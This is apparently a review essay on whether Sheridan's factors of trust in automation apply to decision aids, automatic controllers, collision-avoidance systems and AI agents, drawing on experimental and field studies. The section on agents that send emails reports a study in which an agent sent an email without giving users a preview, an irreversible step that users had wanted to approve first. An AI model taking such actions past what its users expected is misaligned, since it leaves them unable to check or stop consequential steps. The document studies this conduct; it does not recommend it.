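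Some errors in advice also escape notice. In Muir's work on process control, trust fell as faults grew larger. Kelly and colleagues contrast this with a study by Moffa and Stokes of a medical decision-support system, which medical staff began to doubt only when its errors were large, possibly because they deferred to it as an expert. Moffa and Stokes also found evidence that frequent errors are harder to allow for in medicine, because each diagnosis is different. A doctor therefore has no standard correction to apply, whereas a plant operator can turn up a pump that always delivers too little.

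### Madsen and Gregor's five components

Madsen and Gregor accompanied their definition of trust with a 25-item questionnaire, with five items for each of five components. They chose the five components with the most predictive validity from a list of ten. The matches with Sheridan's factors in the table are approximate.

| Component | What the items ask | Closest of Sheridan's factors |
|---|---|---|
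| Perceived reliability | Does the system work properly, and respond in the same way under the same conditions? | Reliability |
| Perceived technical competence | Are its methods and knowledge sound, and is its advice as good as an expert's? | No single match; overlaps with reliability and usefulness |
| Perceived understandability | Can the user follow what it does and get the advice they need? | Understandability |
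| Faith | Does the user believe advice without knowing that it is correct? | None |
| Personal attachment | Does the user like the system, and would they miss it? | None, though missing it may partly reflect dependence |

Madsen and Gregor divide the sources of trust into those based on thought (reliability, competence and understandability) and those based on feeling (faith and attachment). Faith is the component most closely tied to advice that users cannot check. But a high faith score does not show that the aid deserves that faith. Two drivers who believe everything their route planners recommend could score the same, even if one planner is excellent and the other is poor.

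Thirteen of the 25 items mention advice or decisions, so most of the questionnaire would need rewriting for a fuel warning light. Any comparison that uses the questionnaire therefore favors decision aids. If the questions make more sense for decision aids, that may only be because Madsen and Gregor wrote them for such systems.

According to Kelly and colleagues, Madsen and Gregor claimed to have shown that the scale was valid and reliable. But *Human Computer trust*, a short assessment from Aalto University, notes that no one had reported a full validation. It also describes the components based on feeling as the strongest indicators of trust. If that is right, Sheridan's seven factors leave out an important part of trust in decision aids, because none of them covers faith or liking.

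The choice of questionnaire can also affect which factors appear to matter. Jian and colleagues' 12-item scale covers users' familiarity with a system but not their understanding of it, while Madsen and Gregor's scale covers understanding but not familiarity directly. An explanation that makes an aid easier to understand could therefore raise trust scores on Madsen and Gregor's scale without changing them on Jian and colleagues' scale.

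### Trust that depends on conditions

*Trust in decision aids* (Cohen, Parasuraman and colleagues, 1997) combines a model that ties trust to the conditions under which an aid does well or badly with a strategy for training users. In this approach, users have to judge whether to trust the aid in each case rather than rely on a single overall level of trust.

A search task shows why this can help. *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues, 2021) builds a model of trust from an experiment in which participants looked for a target in overhead images. For each image, they chose whether an automated assistant or a human commander would point them towards the target. The assistant answered at once but was right only 70% of the time, while the commander was always right but took five seconds. Information about the number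 of sensors and the age of their data was meant to help participants judge when the assistant would be right.

Suppose that following a wrong pointer wastes 20 seconds. The user then loses an average of 0.3 × 20 = 6 seconds per image with the assistant, compared with 5 with the commander. Someone who knows only the overall reliability should always choose the commander. Now suppose the assistant is right 90% of the time with fresh data and 50% with old data, and half the images use each kind. Its overall reliability is still 70%. But a user who knows which data is fresh can use the assistant for those images, losing 2 seconds on each, and the commander for the rest, losing 5, so the average falls to 3.5 seconds. The assistant is now worth using because the user knows when to trust it.

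Lebiere and colleagues suggest that people learn such conditions from memory. In their computer model, each experience consists of a situation, a choice and an outcome. Leaving out random variation, the strength of a memory is:

A = log(Σ tⱼ⁻ᵈ)

Here tⱼ is the time since each encounter with that memory, and d sets how quickly the memory fades. If d is 0.5, an encounter one minute ago adds 1 to the sum and an encounter 100 minutes ago adds 0.1. In a new situation, the model combines the outcomes of similar past cases, giving more weight to stronger memories. Its estimate of the assistant's reliability was similar to participants' ratings.

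A model like this can use only observed outcomes, so it does not explain how drivers come to trust a route planner when they never find out whether the other road was faster.

### What a bad recommendation costs

When users learn the outcome, they respond more strongly to bad advice than to good advice. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) showed this in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*. Their 75 participants studied a series of pictures and then completed 40 memory tests. In each test, participants chose which of two pictures they had seen before, received a recommendation from an aid, and chose again. They then learned whether their final answer was right and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

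| Participant's first answer | Recommendation | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

When the participant's own answers were the same, a bad recommendation lowered trust about three times as much as a good one raised it. Good recommendations raised trust more among participants who had been wrong on their own than among those who had been right. Bad recommendations lowered trust more when the participant ended up with the wrong answer. They also seemed to lower it more when the participant had been right at first, but that difference was not statistically significant.

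These averages imply that an aid can be right most of the time and still lose trust. For a participant who is always right alone and never changes an answer, trust stays level when 1.2r = 3.7(1 − r), where r is the aid's reliability. This gives r ≈ 0.76, so such a person would gradually lose trust in an aid that is right 70% of the time. The calculation assumes that the size of each gain or loss in trust stays constant. Losing trust would be harmless in this case, because someone who is always right doesn't need the aid.

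Average trust after the last test was 57, 74 and 82 in the groups whose aid was 70%, 80% and 90% reliable. The size of each change in trust did not differ significantly between the groups, so Yang and colleagues attribute the final differences to the number of errors participants had seen. Their experiment therefore supports reliability as a factor in trust. It also gives some support to dependence, because participants who could not do the task alone needed the aid more.

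Participants could not check the advice before using it, but they found out within seconds whether it had been right. Many real decision aids give no such feedback. The effect of the final outcome on trust is also a concern, because users may lose little trust in an aid after it makes a mistake if they happen to escape the consequences. Trusting the aid also led 63 of the 75 participants to replace a right answer with a wrong one at least once.

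### When a person gives different advice

Users sometimes have to choose between an aid's advice and another person's. In 2002, two aircraft collided in mid-air after their automated systems told one crew to descend and the other to climb. The crew told to climb descended instead, following an air traffic controller's instruction. Pearson, Welk and colleagues (2016) cite this accident in *Differences in Trust between Human and Automated Decision Aids* as a reason to study such conflicts.

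In one experiment, 126 students chose the safest of three routes for a military convoy. A map of enemy territory and past bomb sites favoured one route, and an intelligence officer in a video recommended another. The students did not rely significantly more on one source than the other. Those who reported a higher workload trusted the map less, and those who saw more risk in the situation trusted the officer more. But neither workload nor perceived risk was significantly associated with the route they chose.

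This is weak evidence about decision aids. Pearson and colleagues acknowledge that the map was not true automation, since it pointed to an answer without taking over any of the task. Each student made only one choice, and the workload questionnaire had poor internal consistency. An earlier 40-participant experiment by Lyons and Stokes found that people relied more on automation when the risk was higher. The convoy study did not vary any of Sheridan's seven factors. It is more useful as an example of trust ratings that differ between people without a matching difference in reliance.

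The cause of an aid's errors may matter as well as their number. A faulty sensor might affect only one kind of recommendation, but an enemy who tampered with the aid could make any recommendation misleading. In *Assessment of operator trust*, Bisantz and Seong tested how the cause of a failure affects people's trust in an aid and their use of it. Their results gave some support to the factors in their theoretical framework. If people trust two aids with the same error rate differently because the errors have different causes, reliability alone cannot predict trust. Robustness is the closest of Sheridan's factors to this idea, because the cause of a failure may show when to expect another.

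### Do explanations improve calibration?

Understandability should separate decision aids from simple devices more clearly than any other factor. However, an explanation might persuade people to accept more advice without helping them tell good advice from bad.

In Oduor's simulated-city experiment, showing participants the aid's procedure affected their reported trust. But she measured trust with Madsen and Gregor's questionnaire, which counts understandability as part of trust. If a display raised each of the five understandability answers by one point and changed nothing else, the average of all 25 answers would rise by 0.2, even if no one became more willing to follow the aid. Oduor analysed the five components separately, which makes this problem detectable. She also counted how many suggestions participants carried out, though her main findings concern reported trust and performance.

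*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet et al., 2003) gives clearer evidence of a problem. Students used an aid to decide whether photographs of terrain contained a camouflaged soldier. They trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted even a reliable aid, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. The explanation increased trust and reliance, even when this was unwarranted.

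The same explanation can help with one aid and do harm with another. Suppose, as an invented example, that users answer yes-or-no questions, and that without an explanation they follow 60% of good advice and 40% of bad advice. With an explanation, they follow 80% of good advice and 60% of bad advice. The gap is still 20 percentage points, so users are no better at telling good advice from bad.

| Aid's reliability | Users' accuracy without explanation | Users' accuracy with explanation |
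|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 72% |
| 40% | 60% | 56% |

Users are right when they accept good advice or reject bad advice, so their accuracy with the explanation is (0.8 × 0.8) + (0.2 × 0.4) = 0.72 for the better aid. An experiment that tested only a reliable aid would show that the explanation improved performance, but might not reveal that it had only made people more compliant.

Other explanations do seem to improve calibration. Kelly and colleagues describe research by Simpson on a naval command-and-control aid that could explain its decision model and how it dealt with uncertainty. The explanations helped operators predict when the aid would be right, so they could adjust their trust to the situation instead of trusting it blindly or questioning every decision. Accuracy and predictability affected their trust most. This research strongly supports applying Sheridan's list to decision aids,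 since it studied the kind of system he wrote the list for.

The difference may come from what the explanations covered. Knowing why an aid makes mistakes can make them seem excusable, but users can tell which advice to check if they know when the aid is likely to err. In Dzindolet and others' earlier experiments, students performed better when they knew the conditions in which the aid was likely to err, which fits this interpretation. But the studies also differed in their users and tasks, so a direct comparison would need to give similar users the two kinds of explanation for the same aid.

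Researchers have raised the same concern about AI. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues ran an online experiment with 200 people to test whether explanations intended to improve calibration also increase "negative consultations". Lebiere and colleagues warn that an attacker could make an aid less accurate without changing the information it displays about itself. Users who had learned to rely on that information would then trust the aid at the wrong times.

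Understandability can still fit decision aids well even if this objection is right. To fit, a factor must help predict reliance, and an explanation that makes people follow advice more often, whether it is right or wrong, does affect reliance. But the objection does mean that a designer who wants well-calibrated trust cannot assume an explanation will produce it.

### Language-model advisers

*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* compared its language-model assistant with its dashboard in an experiment with 134 industrial managers. Both used the same simulated factory data. Each manager used one of them for three tasks, each of which required combining more information than the last.

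| Task | Accuracy with assistant | Accuracy with dashboard | Time with assistant | Time with dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 93% | 86% | 81 seconds | 118 seconds |
| Medium | 87% | 83% | 209 seconds | 181 seconds |
| Complex | 47% | 50% | 380 seconds | 339 seconds |

Managers reported a lower mental workload and were more accurate with the assistant, but both advantages shrank as the tasks became more complex. They were clearly faster with it only in the simple task. The assistant's usefulness therefore varied with the task, which meets one of the conditions for usefulness to work as a trust factor. But all the managers did the tasks in the same order, so practice may explain part of the change.

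The managers were no more willing to act on the assistant's information alone than on the dashboard's, but they were more willing to rely on the assistant if they could verify its information with another analytical tool. This fits the idea that they found the assistant's answers hard to check. A second tool may also add less for people who already have a dashboard, which is itself an analytical tool. The researchers asked about intentions and did not observe whether managers acted on unverified answers.

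The assistant used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is far behind the models available in late 2026, so its accuracy is a poor guide to the accuracy of newer advisers. A better model's answers would not necessarily be easier to check, because that depends partly on whether the interface shows the evidence. The researchers recommend combining conversation with charts that users can inspect.

Reliability and robustness need separate measures in a language-model adviser. Suppose a model answers 97% of a set of questions correctly on a single try, but only 86% correctly on all five tries when those tries include both repeats and close variants of each question.

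The single-try score measures reliability. The lower score also reflects robustness, but it does not distinguish between a model giving different answers to the same question and a model failing when the question changes slightly. Madsen and Gregor would count different answers to the same question as unreliability, since one of their reliability items is whether a system responds the same way under the same conditions.

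A score could fall to 86% even if the variants were no harder than the original questions. If a model had a 97% chance of answering correctly each time, independently of its other answers, it would be right five times in a row about 0.97⁵ = 86% of the time. If it always failed the same 3% of questions and always passed the rest, its score would stay at 97%. The fall would therefore show that the errors were not confined to a few questions the model always got wrong. To isolate robustness, a researcher would compare the model's score on repeats of the same question with its score on variants.

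One correct answer is therefore limited evidence that the next will be correct. A manager who gets the right figure for one machine may get a wrong one after rephrasing the question or asking about another machine. Knowing the adviser's weak points would help users decide which answers to check, such as those based on charts if it misreads charts more often than text.

### How far the experiments support a better fit

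The experiments do not cover all seven factors equally.

| Research | Factors it bears on | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Oduor | Reliability and understandability | Reported trust and performance |
| Dzindolet and colleagues | Reliability and understandability | Reported trust and reliance |
| Simpson | Reliability and understandability | Trust and acceptance |
| Yang and colleagues | Reliability and, indirectly, dependence | Trust after each recommendation |
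| Bisantz and Seong | Robustness, indirectly | Trust and use of the aid |
| Pearson and colleagues | None directly | Trust and choice of route |
| *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* | Usefulness and understandability | Performance, workload and intended reliance |

Understandability has the best support after reliability, and Dzindolet and colleagues' experiments link it to people's behavior as well as their self-reports. Support for usefulness, robustness and dependence is indirect, and none of these experiments isolates familiarity or explication of intention. The experiments therefore support the claim that reliability alone does not explain trust in decision aids, but not the stronger claim that all seven factors matter.

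These studies also cannot show that Sheridan's factors fit decision aids better than simple devices, because none of them includes a simple device. Knowing the limits of a simple device such as an alarm also affects reliance, so finding that understanding affects reliance on decision aids does not establish a difference. A better test would use one aid with constant reliability and vary both how easily users can check its advice and what they know about its limits. If understandability matters because aids are complex, knowing the aid's limits should change reliance more when its advice is hard to check. Spain and Bliss found this pattern for an aid's reputation when they made radar images harder to read, but reputation is not one of Sheridan's factors.

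## Automation that acts: process plants, railways, aircraft and AI agents

An automatic controller carries out its decisions without a person having to accept each one first. People rely on it by leaving it running. When they doubt it, they can watch it closely, override it or switch it off. Sheridan's factors apply to such machines if they help predict which of these people do.

### A simulated pasteurisation plant

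Much of the evidence on trust in automatic control comes from a simulated plant that pasteurises milk. Yang and colleagues describe the version that Lee and Moray used in 1992. Participants ran two pumps and a heater, and could control each by hand or leave it on automatic. They completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each one. A pump responded inaccurately on trials 26 and 40. According to *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy*, the pump failed on a single trial one day and on every trial another day. Trust rose slightly while the pump worked well and fell sharply after the faults.

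Muir and Moray ran two experiments with a similar task and found that operators based their trust mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence reduced trust significantly, even when it had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Operators used automation they trusted and monitored it less, and they did the work by hand when they distrusted it. In the experiment with 17 military aviators, by contrast, trust did not predict how much they used automation.

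Kelly and colleagues report that a faulty pump display lowered plant operators' trust in the same pump's control system, which worked well, but not in similar systems that were independent of it. A designer who puts several functions into one component therefore risks losing users' trust in all of them when one fails.

Competence may have dominated these results partly because the experimenters varied it. Kelly and colleagues note that most research on trust in automation has examined how faults affect trust. Participants who all learn to run the same simulated plant probably differ less in how well they understand it, so these studies were unlikely to detect an effect of understanding.

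Later repeats of Muir and Moray's experiments did not reproduce all of their findings. The original operators seemed to base their trust first on faith, then on dependability and finally on predictability, the reverse of the order that Rempel and colleagues proposed for couples. In the repeats, dependability best predicted trust at the start. This affects the account of how trust develops more than the finding about competence, since a dependable pump also does its job.

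### Predicting trust from one trial to the next

Lee and Moray also built an equation that predicts an operator's trust on each trial. In the form that *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* gives, with shorter names for the terms, it is:

T(t) = φ₁T(t − 1) + A₁P(t) + A₁φ₂P(t − 1) + A₂F(t) + A₂φ₃F(t − 1) + a(t)

T(t) is trust on trial t, and T(t − 1) is trust on the previous trial. P is the plant's performance, and F is the fault. φ₁ is the share of earlier trust that carries over. A₁ and A₂ are the weights of performance and faults, and A₂ should be negative because faults reduce trust. φ₂ and φ₃ are the weights of the previous trial's performance and fault relative to the current trial's. a(t) is variation that the other terms do not explain.

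To illustrate the equation with invented numbers, suppose φ₁ is 0.6, A₂ is −2, φ₃ is 0.2 and performance stays constant. A fault of size 1 that lasts one trial lowers trust by 2 points. On the next trial, trust is still 1.6 points below its starting level, because 1.2 points carry over from the earlier loss and the previous trial's fault takes off another 0.4. The shortfall then shrinks to 0.96, 0.58 and so on, although the pump has worked perfectly since the fault. If the fault continues, the shortfall grows from 2 points to 3.6, then 4.56, and approaches 6, so an operator who began at 9 out of 10 would end up near 3.

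In the example, a single fault has almost no effect on trust after six more trials. This fits Kelly and colleagues' summary of the research, in which operators bring a certain level of trust to the task and only their one or two most recent experiences change it. A commander using a system that rarely acts would have few recent experiences, so there would be little data to put into the equation.

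The equation can also predict impossible ratings. A lasting fault twice as severe would lower trust by 12 points on a ten-point scale. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) notes that researchers have to cut off such predictions at the ends of the scale. It proposes a model in which trust levels off after repeated experience with the same machine. This model predicted 39 participants' ratings more accurately than an equation like Lee and Moray's. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) uses a model that switches between several linear equations, so trust can respond more strongly to bad performance than to good.

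All three models predict trust from how well the machine performs. None has a term for whether the operator understands the machine or knows what it will do next, so even accurate predictions would not show that these factors are unimportant. Lee and Moray also told participants that they would assess "the plant's performance" on four criteria, one of which was trust. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* points out that this wording may have led participants to tie their trust ratings to performance.

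### Trust compared with self-confidence

An operator who trusts a controller may still prefer to do the job by hand. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reports four experiments with the pasteurisation plant. Trust, self-confidence and each operator's bias together accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used the three automatic controllers. The biases matched operators' general attitudes towards automation.

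Suppose two operators both rate their trust in the heater's controller at 6 out of 10. The one who rates her confidence in controlling it by hand at 8 will probably switch to manual control, while the one who rates his at 4 will probably leave the controller on. The percentages therefore overstate what trust alone can predict.

Self-confidence is related to dependence, though only dependence is on Sheridan's list. Dependence concerns the alternatives to the automation, and self-confidence is the operator's opinion of one alternative, controlling the process manually. The two can differ, as when an overconfident operator needs the controller more than she thinks.

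Trust and self-confidence also seem to have different causes. Kelly and colleagues report that trust falls because of real or apparent faults in the system, while self-confidence falls after operators' own bad experiences, such as accidents. But when a process goes wrong, operators can't always tell whether they or the system caused it. In experiments by Lewandowsky and others, faults in automation lowered both trust and self-confidence, and both recovered during fault-free operation. Operators who can't see what a controller is contributing could therefore lose confidence in themselves because of the controller's faults.

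### Signallers and automatic route setting

Balfe, Sharples and Wilson wanted to know whether the laboratory findings held for experienced operators of a real system. They studied Automatic Route Setting, which has run parts of the British railway for decades. It uses the timetable to set each train's path and decides which goes first when trains run late. In normal conditions, it can run every timetabled train.

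Signallers supervise the automatic route-setting system and try to minimise delays. They can turn it off completely, but few do except during extreme disruption. More often, they block it from one section of track or set a route before it does. The system does not show which route it will set next, so they have to judge from experience when to step in.

The researchers made three observations at each of eight workstations in four signalling centres, for a total of 24. Each 90-minute observation began at 4:30 p.m., and every five seconds an observer recorded what the signaller was doing. The researchers observed three men twice, so there were 21 signallers, each with at least five years' experience of the system.

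On average, signallers spent 48% of the time monitoring, 9% intervening and 22% on "quiet time", such as chatting or making tea. They spent most of the rest on planning and communication. The shares varied widely, from 1% to 19% for intervention and from 4% to 66% for quiet time. Signallers at the same workstation dealt with almost the same trains, so the researchers attributed much of the variation to the individual.

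After the observation, each signaller rated his agreement with 19 statements on a five-point scale. For each activity, the researchers compared each signaller with others at the same workstation and placed him in a low, medium or high group. They then tested whether the low and high groups had answered differently. After exclusions, the analysis included 19 signallers.

| Subject of the statements | Number of statements | Differed with intervention | Differed with quiet time |
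|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Reliability | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Predictability | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Competence | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Faith | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Information on intended actions | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Overall trust | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Robustness, dependability and personal attachment | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Signallers who intervened less were more likely to agree that they understood how the system worked and why it made its decisions. They also reported more faith in it, more overall trust and more confidence that it would work properly. Signallers with more quiet time found it easier to understand what the system did. None of the answers differed between signallers who monitored a little and those who monitored a lot. In the pasteurisation experiments, however, operators monitored the automation more when they distrusted it.

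Balfe and colleagues conclude that understanding, rather than reliability or competence, was the main difference between signallers who intervened often and those who did not. The evidence is suggestive but thin. They compared only eight signallers who intervened less with five who intervened more. They also tested 19 statements against three activities, which makes 57 tests, and at the usual 5% threshold about three would appear significant by chance if there were no real differences. They found nine, more than chance would usually produce, but answers to related statements tend to rise and fall together, so the nine are not independent evidence. None of the nine would pass a strict correction for 57 tests, which requires a probability below about 0.001.

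Signallers who intervened less were more likely to agree that the system gave explicit information on its intended actions, although it did not show any of them its next route. Some may have trusted the system and so rated it more favourably on every question, including those about understanding. Alternatively, those who knew the system well may have worked out what it would do next from the trains and the timetable, and answered as if it had shown them.

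Reliability may have mattered less because signallers agreed about it. They generally rated the system's mechanical reliability highly, and they all said the system performed well in normal conditions. They also strongly disagreed that it performed well in disruption. Balfe and colleagues partly accept this explanation, noting that safety-critical systems are always likely to be mechanically reliable. If the system had started to fail at half the workstations, reliability might well have become the strongest factor.

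It is also unclear whether understanding reduced intervention, because a signaller who leaves the system alone sees more of its decisions and may come to understand it better. Ninety minutes of observation may also not capture a signaller's habits. One man behaved almost identically in both of his observations, but another intervened far more in one than in the other, even though he was at the same workstation and it was reportedly running smoothly on both days.

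The results from the railway and the pasteurisation plant are therefore less contradictory than they appear. In the plant simulation, the machine's competence changed from trial to trial and operators responded to those changes. On the railway, signallers were familiar with the automation's competence, which was fairly constant, so differences in their trust could depend more on how well they understood it. Both systems act on their own decisions, so their level of automation cannot explain the difference in results.

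### When the machine takes control

When the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System detects that a fighter aircraft is about to hit the ground, it takes control, pulls the aircraft up and then returns control to the pilot. Earlier systems only warned the pilot, which did not help if the pilot was unconscious or too disoriented to respond correctly.

*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) reports interviews with 15 experimental test pilots about what made them trust or distrust the system. Avoiding false alarms mattered most. The designers' priorities were, in order, to do no harm, not to impede the pilot, and to avoid collision. A system that pulled up too early would interfere with low flying, so the designers had to find out how late pilots wanted it to act.

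Pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up when they reached the limit of their own comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. The results gave the designers a "nuisance budget", the time between when pilots stop regarding a pull-up as a nuisance and the last moment when it can still clear the ground. Earlier efforts had measured the limit by height above the ground rather than by time.

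The other influences on pilots' trust match several of Sheridan's factors. Pilots had seen in tests that the system was highly reliable; its designers aimed to prevent up to 98% of the kinds of accident that had occurred. Two arrows on the display move together as the aircraft approaches the point where the system will act, which is a form of explication of intention. The system levels the wings and pulls up at 5 g, as pilots are trained to do. This is familiarity in a different sense from Sheridan's, because pilots knew the manoeuvre from their own flying before they experienced the system.

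The interviews show that these factors are meaningful for a machine that acts without consent. They are weaker evidence that the factors predict reliance, because Lyons and colleagues did not compare pilots who left the system on with pilots who turned it off. Test pilots may also judge the system differently from pilots in ordinary squadrons. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* dates the wider research project to 2012–2014, and the Air Force began using the system across its fleet only in September 2014.

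### Trust when there is no time to choose

The Aviationist's *Watch an F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System save an unconscious pilot* (2016) describes a student pilot who lost consciousness during a training manoeuvre that reached 8.4 g. His aircraft went into a steep, uncontrolled descent, and the system automatically pulled it up. The student relied on the system completely, but because he was unconscious, neither trust nor distrust could have affected what he did at that moment.

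Inagaki, whose work Kelly and colleagues summarise, argues that automation must have the authority to act when events move too fast for an operator to respond. This is a reason for designers to give a machine control, but it does not guarantee that users will accept this. Pilots can turn off the collision avoidance system.

Trust can therefore affect a pilot's decisions before the emergency, including whether to leave the system on and how to fly with it on. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who believe it will always save them may fly more aggressively and use it as a combat tool. The arrows could add to this risk because they show how close the aircraft can go before the system acts. Better information about what a machine will do may encourage people to use it in ways its designers did not plan for.

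Trust can still matter at a high level of automation. A fighter pilot may be unconscious when the system pulls the aircraft up, but has a choice beforehand, unlike the operators of a reactor with an automatic shutdown. Researchers who want to measure trust in such systems need to look for the last decision the user can still make.

That decision often comes before the user has seen the machine act. In an online survey of 142 operational fighter pilots, only about 12% reported that the system had ever activated while they were flying. The rest had no activations of their own to judge it by. Lee and Moray's equation updates trust after each experience, so it is of little use in explaining these pilots' trust. They have to rely on training, demonstrations, colleagues' opinions and their knowledge of how the system works.

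### Agents that send emails

An AI agent can do a wider range of things than the other machines in this section. A collision avoidance system has one manoeuvre, and automatic route setting only sets routes. A general-purpose agent may search files, write documents and send messages during one task, so users cannot list its possible actions in advance. They have to judge both whether the agent should take an action and whether it performs that action well.

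In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) asked 20 computer science undergraduates to complete five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. None had used OpenClaw or a comparable agent before. The tasks used invented documents and a test email account. After each task, students answered several questions on a scale of 1 to 5, including how successful the agent had been, how much they trusted it and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

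| Task | Success | Trust | Wish to approve actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Recommend one of three internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check that an assignment is ready to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

When asked what was most confusing or risky about the email task, all 20 students mentioned that the agent sent the email without showing a preview. The researchers had classed the submission check as the task with the highest stakes, because submitting the wrong assignment could lower a student's grade. But students trusted the agent about as much with that task as with the low-stakes ones. The agent only identified the right file, which students could look at before submitting, whereas the email had already reached another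 person and nobody could take it back.

Pochampally and colleagues call the students' reaction "delegation regret", meaning the user accepts that the agent did the job competently but regrets that it acted without permission. The schedule task produced a milder version, in which eight students found the schedule useful but were surprised that the agent had saved a file to their folder.

The label fits the email task imperfectly. The written task was to draft and send an email, and one student acknowledged telling the agent to send it but still expected a chance to review it first. Some students therefore wanted to approve the email again just before the irreversible step, even though they had authorised the action in general. Students also rated the email as the least successful task, so lower trust may partly reflect a worse result, as the laboratory research on competence would predict.

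Other features of the experiment make the cause hard to isolate. Every student did the tasks in the same order. The email and the submission check were different kinds of action, and they also differed in whether they could be reversed and whether an outsider saw them. The researchers acknowledge these limits and note that the result is partly a reaction to one agent that acts without previews. The students also had to use the agent for every task, so their ratings show their preferences but not whether they would rely on it. Experiments that vary an agent's autonomy while keeping the task the same can separate some of these influences.

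The transparency ratings are relevant to Sheridan's list. Students rated how well they had understood, before the agent acted, what it would do. These ratings did not differ significantly between tasks, while trust and the wish for approval did. This suggests that a difference in understanding was not the main reason for their reaction to the email. With only 20 students, though, the study could have missed a moderate difference. Average transparency was lowest for the email, at 3.20, and highest for the file search, at 4.00.

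Students' trust also varied between tasks, even though the same agent did all of them. Muir and Moray found that distrust of one function could spread to another function of the same component. The two results are compatible because the student study does not show whether a bad email would have reduced trust in the agent's file searches. An agent's functions usually share one underlying model, so a serious error in one function might give users good reason to doubt the others.

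### Does the older research still apply?

Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) argue in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* that researchers developed much of the theory of trust in automation for structured tasks, fairly stable feedback and decisions based on a single source of information. AI systems may instead give varying answers that users have to reconcile with conflicting evidence.

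In the pasteurisation experiments, each trial ended with a measurable output, and participants could see how the plant had performed before they rated their trust. Someone who asks an AI agent to email a professor gets no comparable score, because the professor may not reply, or may reply politely to a bad email. Lee and Moray's equation requires a performance value for every trial, which the user does not have in such cases.

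The argument is less convincing when applied to the whole field. Automatic route setting has to deal with late trains and disruption, and fighter pilots judge a system that most of them have never seen act. Research on those systems still found that understanding, reliability and familiarity play a role. Fike and colleagues also wrote about systems that advise, so applying their point to agents that act extends it.

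Their own evidence comes from six studies, only one of which deliberately exposed people to AI errors. In that study, participants' reliance on the AI fell less than their stated trust did. Researchers who measure trust in agents by asking users about it may therefore misjudge how much users rely on them. A user who reports much less trust after an agent writes a bad email may go on delegating emails almost as often as before.

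### Sheridan's moral attributes

Sheridan expects trust in more intelligent automation to resemble trust in another person. He therefore proposes adding the six attributes he takes from Haidt's account of morality. For a machine, they mean roughly the following:

| Attribute | What the automation does |
|---|---|
| Care | Takes account of the user's aims and limits, and does no harm |
| Liberty | Lets the user choose how to work with it, and copes with the user's mistakes |
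| Fairness | Behaves consistently, and does not act against the user's apparent intentions unless safety is at significant risk |
| Loyalty | Remembers the user's way of working and adapts to it |
| Authority | Does what the user asks, with enough knowledge for the task |
| Sanctity | Communicates politely and clearly |

Fairness comes closest to the complaint about the email, because it concerns what a machine may do against the user's wishes. Sheridan allows an exception for safety and says that the automation should then explain why it departed from those wishes. Collision avoidance fits this exception, but an unwanted email does not. If a disoriented pilot is steering towards the ground, the system acts against the pilot's steering but in line with the pilot's wish to survive.

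As Sheridan says, the proposal has no data behind it. The boundaries between its attributes are also unclear. Authority, defined as doing what the user asks with enough knowledge, sounds much like competence, so a survey might find that users do not distinguish it from reliability. The moral attributes also apply to simple machines. In his espresso maker example, Sheridan counts a gaudy design as a failure of sanctity and scalded fingers as a failure of care. If these attributes matter for a kitchen gadget, they cannot show that a machine has reached a higher level of automation.

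He predicts that people will differ more in what they want from intelligent automation than in what they want from simpler machines. Haidt found that American political groups give different weights to the six attributes, with liberals stressing care and libertarians stressing liberty. If people apply similar values to machines, some users would object to an agent that restricted their choices for their own protection, while others would welcome it. Researchers could test this by asking liberals and libertarians to use the same agent and recording which restrictions they turned off.

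### What carries over and what to add

All seven of Sheridan's factors still have meaning when a machine acts. Reliability has the strongest support, from the pasteurisation plant and the test pilots. The evidence for understandability is weaker and comes mainly from the railway. Explication of intention matters more than it does for an alarm, because a machine that acts always has a next action to announce. The arrows on a pilot's display and a preview of an email give the user time to object or prepare.

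The seven factors leave out whether the user has given the machine authority to act. An agent can be reliable, familiar and easy to understand, and still send an email that its user wanted to see first. Authority here means what the user has agreed to let the machine do, whereas the level of automation describes what it can do without approval. Students objected to the email because the agent's level of automation was higher than they wanted for that step.

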